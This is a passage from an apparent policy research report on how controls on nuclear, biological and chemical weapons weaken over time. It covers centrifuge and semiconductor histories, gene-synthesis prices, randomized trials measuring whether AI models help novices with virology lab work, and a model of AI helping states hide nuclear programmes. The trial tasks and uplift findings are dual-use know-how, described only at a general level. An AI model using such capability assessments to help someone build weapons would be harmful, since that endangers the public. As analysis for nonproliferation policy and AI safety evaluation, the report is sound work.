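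Russia has no veto in the Australia Group, which has been the most consistent of the four at agreeing changes. The group's main weakness is its membership. China applied to join in the 2000s, but the application stalled because members had concerns about its record on proliferation, and China then lost interest. Bromley and Maletta suggest reviewing the application, along with China's applications to the missile and Wassenaar groups. Admitting China would bring it into the exchange of information on refused sales but would also give another rival government a veto over the lists.

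### Using AI to classify exports

More lists and vaguer rules mean more work for the people who apply them. Classification, or deciding whether an item is on a list, is fairly simple for a physical good, because an exporter can compare its specifications with the thresholds. It is much harder for technical information, especially from research that is still under way. At universities, scientists often have to classify their own work. Brockmann and Héau report that licensing offices in most countries have not grown in line with the workload. Small companies add to it by applying for individual licences when a general one would cover them, because they can't tell whether they qualify.

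Several governments are therefore trying AI. In the most developed example, South Korea's national institute for nuclear nonproliferation uses an AI system to make a first classification of the many items in a reactor export. Australia's defence department offers a public assistant that answers general questions about the country's export laws, with a warning that the answers may be wrong.

General-purpose AI assistants have been less reliable. Smith and colleagues found that they often misclassify a product when given the control lists and a description of it. The assistants lose track of conditions and exceptions, so they flag harmless items and miss controlled ones. The evidence comes from a German export control event reported in January 2026, and newer models may do better. Some companies instead use AI to ask the engineer who knows the product a series of questions and to pass difficult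 cases to specialists.

Licensing offices' past applications are the best material for training AI, but the law may bar the offices from using it, and cybersecurity rules limit which systems the offices can run. Both SIPRI studies stress that an official must make the final decision. Brockmann and Héau also warn that exporters could use AI to describe a controlled item so that it appears uncontrolled. Even an accurate system would only apply the existing list, so it could clear a backlog of applications but not correct a threshold that industry has surpassed.

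## Measuring how fast a chokepoint weakens

How often governments should revise a control list depends on how fast its controls are weakening, and there is no agreed way to measure that. A claim such as "the barrier halves every two years" is meaningless without a definition of the quantity that halves.

The rate of erosion should be the yearly change in a control's power to stop, delay or reveal a weapons programme. The power to stop or reveal programmes is hard to quantify because it requires knowing what share of them controls defeated or outsiders discovered in time, and there have been only seventeen firm attempts to build a nuclear bomb. Delay is easier to quantify in principle because it is measured in years. If a control would have delayed a moderately industrialised country by ten years in 1990 and by five in 2010, its delaying power halved in twenty years. But calculating the delay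 requires knowing how long a programme would have taken without the control, which nobody can observe. Researchers therefore rely on things they can count.

### What people count instead

Input prices have the best data, because sellers publish them. Carlson's DNA prices go back to 1995. But these list prices are what legitimate customers pay. A control is supposed to make weapons buyers pay more than the list price, through smugglers, front companies and wasted purchases, and this extra cost should shrink as the control weakens. The extra cost becomes known only when investigators expose a deal. The list price can also fall without weakening the control, since a supplier can still check orders if DNA costs half as much.

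The number of independent suppliers is harder to track. There are snapshots, such as the count of about 200 companies selling gene-length DNA, but few counts repeated over time. It is also hard to tell which suppliers are independent of one another. During the Cold War the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted sales to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which ran from 1949 to 1994. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a comparison of CoCom with today's American controls on China, describes how the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine refused to sell the Soviets advanced milling machines, then agreed after learning that French firms were selling similar ones. The Soviets used the Japanese machines to make quieter submarine propellers. One firm's breach had led to another's, increasing the number of firms willing to sell such machines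 without any change in the number able to make them.

The main data on the time and staff a programme needs are the programme histories that Kemp and Hymans collected. Hymans's averages rise from about 7 years before 1970 to about 17 afterwards, probably because weaker states were trying rather than because a bomb had become harder to build. Time also depends on how much a government will spend and how urgently it wants a bomb. Staff counts are scarcer, and they depend on how able the staff are. Few countries had 15 people as able as Union Carbide's centrifuge team at Oak Ridge. The medians that Jackson and colleagues found for laboratory techniques come closest to a measured speed, but they cover only techniques that did become easy.

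Another approach is to track the least capable actor to have succeeded. Its major advantage is that it doesn't require estimating what would have happened without controls. Pakistan made bomb material by enriching uranium, for example, so the task was within reach of a state with similar capabilities. But each new attempt gives a weak contender another chance to get lucky, so the lowest capability on record can fall even if the task gets no easier. It can never rise, so it can't show that a control has become stronger. It also rests on a single case, which may owe a great deal to circumstances such as a stolen set of designs.

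The delay that a control adds is the right quantity to measure, but it has the worst data. Most of the data are official estimates, some now declassified. The two most useful sets cover the gas centrifuge in the 1960s and Soviet semiconductors in the 1980s.

### Halving times and what they leave out

The usual way to turn two dated prices into a speed is to calculate a halving time. If a price falls by the same proportion every year, it always takes the same time to halve. After n halvings the old price is 2ⁿ times the new one, so n is ln(old price ÷ new price) ÷ ln 2, where ln is the natural logarithm. Dividing the elapsed years by n gives the formula:

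halving time = elapsed years × ln 2 ÷ ln(old price ÷ new price)

In Carlson's data, a made-to-order gene cost $4.00 per base in 2003 and $0.15 in 2014, a 26.7-fold drop in 11 years. On average, the price halved about every 2.3 years (11 × ln 2 / ln 26.7).

The result depends heavily on which two prices are used. The table's 2026 price is the seven cents that the company Elegen advertised, and its other prices are Carlson's.

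| Prices per base | Result of the formula |
|---|---|
| $4.00 in 2003, $1.00 in 2006 | halves every 1.5 years |
| $4.00 in 2003, $0.15 in 2014 | halves every 2.3 years |
| $0.15 in 2014, $0.07 in 2026 | halves every 11 years |
| $0.02 in 2017, $0.07 in 2026 | doubles every 5 years |

The result in the last line comes from comparing different products, but anyone who picked those two figures in good faith would conclude that the barrier was rising. The formula also assumes a steady fall. The price of genes dropped steeply and then levelled off, so no single halving time describes the whole period.

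A better series would not solve the larger problem that DNA is a small part of the cost of most projects that use it. If a project cost $300,000 and a tenth of that paid for DNA, roughly the proportion in the poliovirus work of 2002, a fall in the price of DNA like the one from 2003 to 2014 would reduce the total to about $271,000, with other costs unchanged. The formula would then give a halving time of about 75 years for the project's cost, against 2.3 years for the price of DNA. The project's true halving time must be shorter, because kits and contract laboratories have cut the other costs too. Calculating it would require a record of what comparable projects cost at different dates, including wages and failed attempts.

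Even that figure would measure only how fast the cost of a research project halves, and a weapon poses further obstacles that money only partly removes. Price cuts also eventually stop mattering, since a fall from $150 to $70 a gene lets in hardly anyone who was previously shut out. The barrier may therefore fall more slowly than DNA prices for years, then fall quickly if someone solves the skill problem, even if DNA prices stay flat.

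### What Union Carbide expected in 1960 and 1964

Gas centrifuges have no price series, but analysts at Union Carbide estimated twice, four years apart, how long different kinds of state would need to build a small secret centrifuge plant for weapons. The National Security Archive sets out the figures, in years, that they gave the Atomic Energy Commission.

| Type of state | 1960 estimate | 1964, without knowledge of American work | 1964, with some knowledge of it |
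|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial, such as Sweden or West Germany | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Intermediate, such as Brazil or Israel | 6.5 | 9 | 7 |
| Non-industrial, such as Egypt | 8, with an industrial state's help | not possible | 9, with foreign advisers and imported equipment as well |

If these estimates measured the barrier, it grew by three years for Sweden between 1960 and 1964, while centrifuges were improving. The National Security Archive does not explain the increase. The Department of Energy removed the 1964 figures from the study when releasing it, but they appear in a summary that the commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, sent to the White House in 1965.

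The table suggests why the two studies differ. For an industrial state with some knowledge of American work, the 1964 figure is five years, the same as in 1960, and for an intermediate state with such knowledge it is only half a year longer than in 1960. The 1960 study came just before the secrecy agreement, when a newcomer could still learn from published German and Dutch results. The 1964 study seems to have added the case of a state working on its own, which had hardly existed before. Experience may have played a part too, because by 1964 Union Carbide had built its own cascade and knew what could go wrong. The two studies may also have used slightly different end points.

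On the first reading, the table gives the estimated delay from secrecy as three years for an industrial state and two for an intermediate one. This is the reverse of the threshold model, in which a control delays the stronger country for less time. Presumably an intermediate state had to spend so long building up its industry that a better design would save it less time. Secrecy and export controls together were supposed to block non-industrial states entirely.

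The 1964 study put Pakistan in this last class. Pakistan got around the block with foreign knowledge and equipment, much as the analysts had described. Kemp estimates that the centrifuge alone took six years, after which Pakistan still had to run a full plant, so nine years was a reasonable guess for the whole job. That guess was far too short for Libya, which had similar help but never built a working plant. Cuba, Egypt and Peru, the other countries the two studies named as examples of the class, have never built an enrichment plant.

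The estimates for stronger states were never properly tested. No industrial state is known to have built a secret centrifuge plant for weapons. Among intermediate states, India and Israel made their first bombs with plutonium, and Brazil gave up its programme. Kemp's average of two years for a simple indigenous centrifuge and Union Carbide's estimate of five to nine years could both be right, because Kemp measured the time to develop the machine, while Union Carbide estimated the time to build a plant and produce enough uranium for a weapon.

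Officials also sometimes underestimated how fast a technology was spreading. In December 1959 C. L. Marshall, the Atomic Energy Commission's director of classification, argued for keeping centrifuges away from China and wrote that the Chinese would not have gaseous diffusion technology "for many years to come". China had already begun building a diffusion plant at Lanzhou, which it finished in 1963.

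### The Soviet lag in semiconductors

The effect of CoCom's controls can also be measured by how many years a target country trails the countries that control the technology. In a CIA-published history of the agency's work, former CIA economist James Noren reports that its analysts estimated in December 1986 that the Soviet Union was eight to nine years behind in developing advanced integrated circuits. Without Western technology, they estimated, it might have been 18 to 19 years behind. The analysts thought Western equipment, most of which the Soviets had obtained illicitly, made up about a third of the critical equipment in the Soviet chip industry.

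The ten-year difference is an estimate of how much the Soviets gained from technology that got past the controls, not of how much the controls delayed them. That delay would be the gap between the actual lag and the lag if the Soviets had been free to buy whatever they wanted. The 1986 report did not estimate it. Merton, an American diplomat writing in 2025, recounts in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* that the report's analysts called export controls only "possibly" a factor and laid more of the blame on Soviet production and management. He adds that the CIA had struggled to measure the effect of Western technology at all.

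A good deal of evidence supports blaming Soviet management. Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, and a 1975 survey found that many stood unused while 85 per cent of design offices still copied drawings by hand. The purchases were legal, so export controls don't explain the waste. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* blamed quarrels between ministries, delayed maintenance and poor customer support, and gave similar reasons for the lag in microelectronics. If the Soviets used imported machines this badly, lifting the controls would have closed less of the gap than the value of the embargoed goods suggests.

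On the other side, *Hard Then, Harder Now* treats as authoritative a study by the economist Philip Hanson, which concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power. The Soviets behaved as if it was. They lobbied hard against it, and by the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were working abroad to steal technology. That effort suggests the embargo hurt them, but it doesn't show how many years it set them back. The military and the chip industry also had better engineers and more money than the design offices with the idle photocopiers, so controls may have mattered more there than in the economy at large.

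Estimates of the lag itself disagreed too. Maurice Mountain, who ran export controls at the Defense Department, said in 1978 that controls had contributed to an American lead in electronics of about two to five years. The department later calculated from stolen KGB papers that the lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 in the mid-1980s. A 1983 intelligence estimate in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* put Soviet technology for future military systems about five years behind the West, with wide variation between fields. The department's later figures show the lead falling by about six years in a decade, but Mountain's figure for 1978 and the CIA's for 1986 together show it growing by several years over much the same period. The department wanted stricter controls, which gave it a reason to stress how much was leaking,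 but much of the disagreement must come from comparing different products.

A lag of this kind measures how far a country trails a technology that keeps improving, which is different from how much a control on a basic weapon has weakened. The historian Chris Miller argues that by the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western semiconductor plant, the West had moved on, so a steady lag of eight years meant that the Soviets were still being kept behind. But if the requirements for a basic weapon stay the same, as Kemp argues for the centrifuge, a country that trails by eight years meets them eight years late, and the control can then no longer deny it the weapon. Likewise, the lag between the best AI models and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, indicates when a given ability will become widely available.

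### Which claims about speed hold up

Claims about a named product over a stated period are well supported. Carlson's price for genes halved about every 2.3 years from 2003 to 2014, but that does not show that the barrier to biological weapons halved at the same rate. The rate also does not hold for later years, since the price nearly stopped falling soon after 2014.

Statements about what has been done are also defensible if they include the conditions. Pakistan's success sets an upper limit on how hard enrichment was for a state in its position, with its opportunities. It does not establish how many other such states could repeat it, and Libya's failure suggests that some could not.

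A claim about delay needs to give a range and say what the delay is measured against. It is defensible to say that officials in 1964 thought ignorance of American work would delay an industrial state by about three years, although this reports an opinion. I know of no way to turn the CoCom figures into an equally clear claim.

Controls often weaken in steps, and the record gives the least support to the idea of a smooth rate. When the centrifuge replaced gaseous diffusion, the power a small secret plant needed fell from hundreds of megawatts or more to about four, by Union Carbide's estimate, which removed one of the best ways of spotting such a plant. The secrecy agreement of 1960 had been in force for hardly 15 years, as Burr notes, when Khan got round it. A curve drawn through the years before his theft would not have predicted it. The CIA's economists also expected a quick adjustment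 in 1961, when they considered a trade embargo by NATO and Japan on the whole Soviet and Chinese bloc. They expected most of the damage in the first six months, after which the bloc could turn to other suppliers.

Merton complains that governments have seldom evaluated export controls rigorously in the 75 years they have used them. Governments could start with records they already hold. A licensing office knows which sales it refused and when, and intelligence agencies sometimes learn, years later, what the buyer used instead. The time between the refusal and the replacement is a measured delay for one item and one buyer. A few dozen such cases, sorted by date, would be better evidence of erosion than any price curve, though they would leave out buyers who found a substitute without anyone noticing.

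## Experiments on whether AI replaces scarce expertise

The price of genes has fallen much faster than beginners have learned to use them. If skill remains scarce after machines and documents have spread, a tool that supplied it would weaken controls more than another drop in prices. Many people expect that tool to be large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, which generate text in reply to questions. Unlike a stolen drawing, a model can respond to follow-up questions or to a photograph of a failed experiment.

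How much AI helps should depend on which kind of skill a person lacks. Language models are trained on the scattered papers and manuals in which experts have recorded much of what they know, but most tacit knowledge was never written down. One would therefore expect AI to help a good deal with planning and less with laboratory work, and to matter most in biology, where the materials are fairly cheap. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) note that governments can limit nuclear threats by controlling bomb material, whereas in biology skill is one of the main obstacles for a novice.

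Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with other available tools. The comparison matters because a beginner with a search engine and instructional videos already has a lot of help.

### A trial with 153 beginners

The best evidence comes from a laboratory trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Researchers recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main methods. Most were undergraduates, and half were in some branch of biology. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone was first trained for four hours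 in using AI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

Participants came to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had five tasks, three of which the researchers called "core" because together they resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a low-risk virus that cannot multiply by itself. Participants received goals but no instructions. The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The team chose its main measure, the share of each group that finished all three core tasks, in advance so that it could not pick the best-looking result afterwards.

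The table gives the success rates from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* and the trial paper.

| Task | With AI | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

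Four people in the AI group finished the core tasks, compared with five in the group without AI. With so few successes, chance matters a great deal, and two more in the AI group would have put it ahead. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

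The separate tasks gave some signs of a benefit. The clearest was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80 per cent succeeded with AI and 63 per cent without. Taken alone, that gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the researchers made many comparisons, and a few such gaps tend to appear by luck. They also split the later tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because people must pass the early steps to reach the later ones, so a group that starts well tends to lead most of the way.

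After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate. In this model, the success rate with AI was about 1.4 times the rate without it for a typical task of this kind, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, so the data are consistent with no effect, although the estimated probability that AI helps was about 86 per cent. The estimate for the whole core sequence was 1.3 times, so multiplying the gain per task across three tasks would overstate the effect.

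### What the trial could have missed

Hong and colleagues designed the trial expecting about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. The actual rates were much lower, which by their calculation left the trial with only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

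Most specialists had expected more participants to finish. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 77 people before the results came out. The median respondent expected 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the internet group to finish. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 40 and 30 per cent, while superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, predicted 16 and 8. The samples were small, but the people who knew the work best seem to have overestimated the beginners most, perhaps because they had forgotten how long it took them to learn.

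The trial was easier than a real project because participants were given a stocked laboratory and did not have to combine the separate tasks into one piece of work. It was harder in other ways because they worked alone for four hours a day, could not study the tasks at home, and had only eight weeks. A determined group could take longer and divide the work.

The trial is also a poor guide to stronger models. A co-author wrote in a post for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, that four new frontier models came out while it was running. Participants got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and to Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before. The internet group's result should stay useful for longer, because newer models can be compared with it. Specialists had disagreed widely about how many beginners could do this work without AI, and under these conditions about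 7 per cent could.

By autumn 2026 nobody had published a laboratory trial of beginners using that year's models. The co-author wants such trials about twice a year and thinks staff are a bigger obstacle than money. The earlier trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. After learning its result, respondents to Parry and colleagues' survey gave a median forecast of 7 per cent for the AI group in a 2026 repeat.

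Other laboratory evidence is more favourable to AI but much weaker. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, Romero-Severson and colleagues gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a common three-day procedure. On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT o1 completed it, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about one time in four, and specialists helped participants who got stuck. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that internal studies by the British government's AI Security Institute found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have AI. That finding alone does not show that AI improved their chances, because some of the beginners in Cambridge succeeded without it.

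### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

In Hong and colleagues' DNA task, participants had to plan the work on a computer and then carry it out. By the original count, 56 people in the AI group requested the right materials but only 12 finished, which seemed at first to confirm that hands-on skill was the obstacle.

Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked that count against the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and the research organisation RAND did the analysis jointly. Many participants who had requested the right materials had also requested wrong ones, and used those instead. Only 29 started their final attempt with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. That is 41 per cent, about twice the rate the original count implied.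 The models had often given bad advice about the plan.

Sixty people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials. As a rough estimate, if all of them had begun with a sound plan and 41 per cent had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished. That is nearly a third of the group, compared with the actual 16 per cent. The real gain would probably be smaller, because people who planned well may also have been better at lab work. Bad advice from AI can't fully explain the low success rate, since only 18 per cent of the internet group, who had no AI, finished this task.

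Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so they think a new trial could find more uplift. Their inference is reasonable, but it is based on the quality of the models' answers, and nobody has watched beginners use those answers in a laboratory. Even with better planning, beginners would still have to complete the virus task, at which only 18 per cent of the AI group succeeded.

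The cell-growing task also complicates the idea that AI cannot help with tacit knowledge. Hong and colleagues expected the task to be difficult because it depends on sterile technique and on judging the health of cells by eye, skills people usually learn from a mentor. More than half of the beginners succeeded without a mentor or AI. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Video evidently conveys some of the skill that text leaves out, and some of what specialists call tacit knowledge may only be hard to put into words.

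### Written tests

AI helps beginners much more with written questions and computer tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little biology experience hard questions and computer tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. Accuracy was about 5 per cent with the internet alone and over 17 per cent with AI. The paper reports this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the two percentages is about 3.4.

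AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, where participants scored 58 per cent without it and 53 per cent with it. They received the key published paper at the start, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the need to search for it. If so, part of AI's value lies in finding the right source. A mistake in the task's instructions makes its results less reliable than those of the other tasks.

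The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives a similar result for written laboratory plans. The odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with AI as for non-experts with only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9). Unlike the interval for the laboratory trial, this one is well above 1.

Models have also kept improving on such tests. In April 2026 SecureBio tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on four of its written biology tests, and the model outscored the human experts on all four. The table compares its scores on three of these tests with the 2025 scores that Zhang and colleagues report.

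| Test | Beginners, internet alone | Beginners with 2025 AI | Experts without AI | GPT-5.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 5% | 28% | 22% | 52% |
| Human pathogens | 10% | 41% | 31% | 65% |
| Molecular biology | no figure | 25% | 33% | 56% |

The scores look low because an answer counts as correct only if it includes every true statement from a list and no false ones. The comparison is slightly unfair to the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and often answered only part of a test, but the gap between them and GPT-5.5 is too wide for these limits to explain.

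Beginners with AI often did worse than the AI alone. On the molecular biology test, a 2025 model alone scored 49 per cent, almost twice the score of beginners who could consult several models. The beginners were sometimes shown the better answer and did not use it.

### Why test scores and laboratory results diverge

The expert who writes a test question has already chosen the relevant details and used the right terms. A beginner at the bench has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, and recognise a bad answer. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is one reason why models that outscore experts on written questions did so little for novices. Participants' opinions changed in a way that fits this explanation: between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

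Poor use of the models may also have contributed. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture, though the models could interpret images. But neither people who used AI more nor those who uploaded more pictures did better at growing cells, so encouraging heavier use would probably not have been enough.

Laboratory work also has to succeed at every stage, whereas a test awards marks for each question. If success at each core task were independent of the others, the AI group's rates of 69, 16 and 18 per cent would mean that about 2 per cent completed all three. The actual figure was 5 per cent, presumably because the same capable people tended to succeed at each task. Even if everyone in the AI group had succeeded at growing cells, the task with the 69 per cent rate, the calculated figure would have risen only to about 3 per cent. A large improvement at one stage does little while another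 stage still stops most people, but a modest improvement at the hardest stage could sharply raise the number who finish.

Real laboratories are also messier than test questions. In an early version of the Los Alamos experiment, a ChatGPT model kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. A later model did not make this mistake, but volunteers complained that its long answers slowed them down. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces a test that uses raw data from routine experiments, because charts and images chosen for scientific papers may not show the ambiguity of ordinary results. This test should show better than older ones whether a model can diagnose a failed experiment, but it does not measure whether a person can carry out the model's advice.

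Some of these gaps will probably narrow sooner than others. Developers can correct wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues' findings suggest that they have already corrected some of it. Users may learn to ask better questions as AI becomes more familiar. Poor manual skill is harder to fix with text, although automated laboratories like the one OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks used could remove some of the handwork.

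### What developers concluded

In July 2025, while the Cambridge trial was still running, OpenAI treated its new ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology under its own safety rules, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI called the rating precautionary and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this.

Two months earlier, Anthropic had similarly released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's own trials with novices contributed to that decision, and note that earlier trials of this kind were very small, with perhaps eight to ten people. In September 2026 Anthropic concluded that its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which covers known weapons, had been reached, but not its higher one, which covers new weapons.

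The ratings are consistent with Hong and colleagues' result, because their trial estimated how much AI helped an average beginner, whereas a developer setting safeguards asks whether it can rule out serious help to anyone. Serious help was easy to rule out when models were weak, because a model that did worse than experts on biology tests was unlikely to be dangerous. Once models outscore the experts, as METR argues in its post, the tests no longer provide that reassurance, and a careful company has to act before it is sure of the danger. METR also says that safeguards probably take months to build, so a company that waits for a trial to find a danger will be too late.

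A company's decision that its model may have crossed a capability threshold is weak evidence that a control has eroded. The company could not rule out the capability, using a definition it wrote and tests it mostly ran itself, but this doesn't show that untrained people can now make a weapon. Developers also had a modest part in the Cambridge trial. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund it and had a representative on the advisory board, though the funders had no authority over the design.

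The higher thresholds mostly concern people who already have expertise, and the evidence about them is thinner. In a 2026 study of 33 people, Anthropic compared biologists with doctorates who had AI with others who had only the internet. The AI users averaged 0.64 on written planning tasks and the others 0.37, but the judges considered even the best plans not fully workable. Nobody has published a laboratory trial with experts. According to METR's post, one would be difficult because experts are harder to recruit than students, success is harder to define when the work is new, and research with dangerous uses needs closer supervision. Yet AI may help trained people with modest resources most, because they can ask precise questions and reject bad answers.

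### Chemistry and nuclear work

AI models have been tested on chemistry questions, but no laboratory trial in chemistry has been published. UK AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each for biology and chemistry. Biologists with doctorates scored about 38 per cent on the biology questions, and chemists with doctorates scored about 48 per cent on the chemistry questions. By 2025 the best models had far outscored the biologists, and their chemistry scores were catching up. Active Site lists chemical synthesis among the skills that future trials could cover.

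Developers usually set a single threshold for chemical and biological weapons together, so their ratings give little information about chemistry alone. Written questions are also a poor test of process know-how. A model may well explain why a reaction overheats in a large vessel, but the biology trial suggests people should not assume that an inexperienced team could use the explanation safely.

There is even less public evidence on whether AI can replace nuclear expertise, partly because proper testing requires people with access to secret information. The Nth Country Experiment suggested that a credible design was never the hardest part of building a nuclear weapon, so a model that could describe a weapon would not remove the main obstacle.

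AI might help more with the engineering. An assistant that diagnosed faults reliably could shorten delays like Iran's with its first centrifuge, at least for a state that already had a workshop and some trained engineers. A test could give engineers a failing machine from a harmless industry and measure how much faster they repaired it with AI than without. Until someone publishes such a test, claims about AI and nuclear programmes rest on analogy with biology, where AI has so far helped beginners much more with written tasks than with laboratory work.

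## Models and forecasts of faster erosion through AI

Nobody has published a test of whether AI helps a government build or hide a centrifuge, so researchers have had to forecast the next ten years by building models or asking specialists what they expect. A model's results follow from its builders' assumptions, and a survey records what informed people believe. Neither provides direct observations of a control weakening, so both are weaker evidence than a laboratory trial or a programme history. But they require people to state how much difference they expect AI to make, and why.

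### A race between hiding and finding

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, Risk Analysis, 2025) describes a race between two groups of technologies. AI and 3D printing may help a state hide a nuclear weapons programme, while satellites and better sensors help others find it. Hiding starts with a score of 20 and finding with 50, because Allison and Herzog think detectors have a clear lead today. Their index is the hiding score minus the finding score, so it starts at −30, and a positive value favours the hider.

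The hiding score follows an S-curve, rising fast and then levelling off at a ceiling of 120. Companies improve AI continuously to make money, but physics and the supply of material eventually limit what a better design can achieve. After t years the score is

P(t) = 120 ÷ (1 + 5e^(−gt))

where g sets the speed of growth. The finding score rises in steps, because governments have tended to improve detection after a crisis, as they did after the discoveries in Iraq. It gains five points in year 3 and four in year 7.

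Three scenarios differ only in g. In "Limited AI", AI levels off at about the ability of a capable graduate student. In "Disruptive AI", the steady progress of 2023 to 2025 continues. In "Transformative AI", the ability to hide a programme grows as fast as the fastest-growing AI abilities did in 2025.

Allison and Herzog also assume 0.05 secret attempts a year worldwide, based on ten technically advanced states that each have a 0.5 per cent chance of trying in a given year. They then test two variations on the basic version. In one, governments make three larger improvements to detection, in years 1, 3 and 6. In the other, states try more often, up to four times the normal rate, once hiding is far ahead of detection. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years.

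| Scenario | Initial doubling time of hiding score | Basic version | Better detection | More attempts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 36 months | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

They conclude that better detection can contain the risk if AI improves at a moderate pace. If it improves very fast, they think governments would gain more from restricting the technology or reducing states' wish for a bomb. They call the index a heuristic, not a prediction. They chose the inputs themselves and concede that the figures for extra attempts rest on "plausibility rather than precedent".

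### What produces the numbers

The results depend almost entirely on when the ability to hide secret programmes overtakes the ability to find them. The formula gives an 89 per cent chance of detection when finding leads by five points and 21 per cent when it trails by five. Nearly every secret programme is caught before the crossover, and about 90 per cent escape soon afterwards. At 0.05 attempts a year, each year after the crossover therefore adds about 0.045 undetected attempts. This approximation closely matches the published figures.

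| Scenario | Crossover | Years left in the decade | Years × 0.045 | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 6.3 years | 3.7 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Disruptive AI | 4.4 years | 5.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Transformative AI | 1.1 years | 8.9 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The basic version's estimate cannot exceed 0.45 undetected attempts per decade, however fast AI improves, and doubling the assumed rate of attempts would double every figure. Allison and Herzog check that rate against the two secret programmes, in Iran and Syria, that they count as having started and been discovered since 1991. That count leaves out undetected programmes, which the model is supposed to estimate.

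The near-zero risk under Limited AI with better detection also depends on ending the analysis at ten years. By Allison and Herzog's formula, hiding overtakes finding after about 10.3 years in that case, though they treat the crossover as never happening. In this model, better detection postpones the crossover by four years under Limited AI but by only about four months under Transformative AI, so the delay depends on how fast hiding improves.

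One of their policy conclusions looks overstated. They assume that outsiders always have at least a 10 per cent chance of finding a programme, and say that raising this minimum to 15 per cent would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios. But in their formula, the risk is proportional to one minus the minimum, so the cut would be about 6 per cent.

The larger problem is that the hiding score relies on a seven-month doubling time, which describes how fast AI was improving at some tasks. Nobody has shown that the ability to hide an enrichment plant grows at the same rate. A better assistant might shorten the design work without changing how much heat the plant gives off. The model also counts every undetected attempt as a success, although only three of the ten projects in Hymans's list that began after 1970 produced a bomb. If that rate still held, the 0.40 undetected attempts under Transformative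 AI would produce about 0.12 new nuclear powers in a decade. AI might raise the success rate, but Allison and Herzog disagree with Montgomery on this point.

### The dispute over the net effect

Montgomery expects AI to change little on balance, because states struggle to adopt new technology and their opponents respond. At first glance, he thinks AI helps those looking for secret programmes more than those hiding them, though he has reservations. In one pilot study, machine learning applied to news articles missed known proliferation risks. He also notes that faked images and false reports could help conceal a secret programme.

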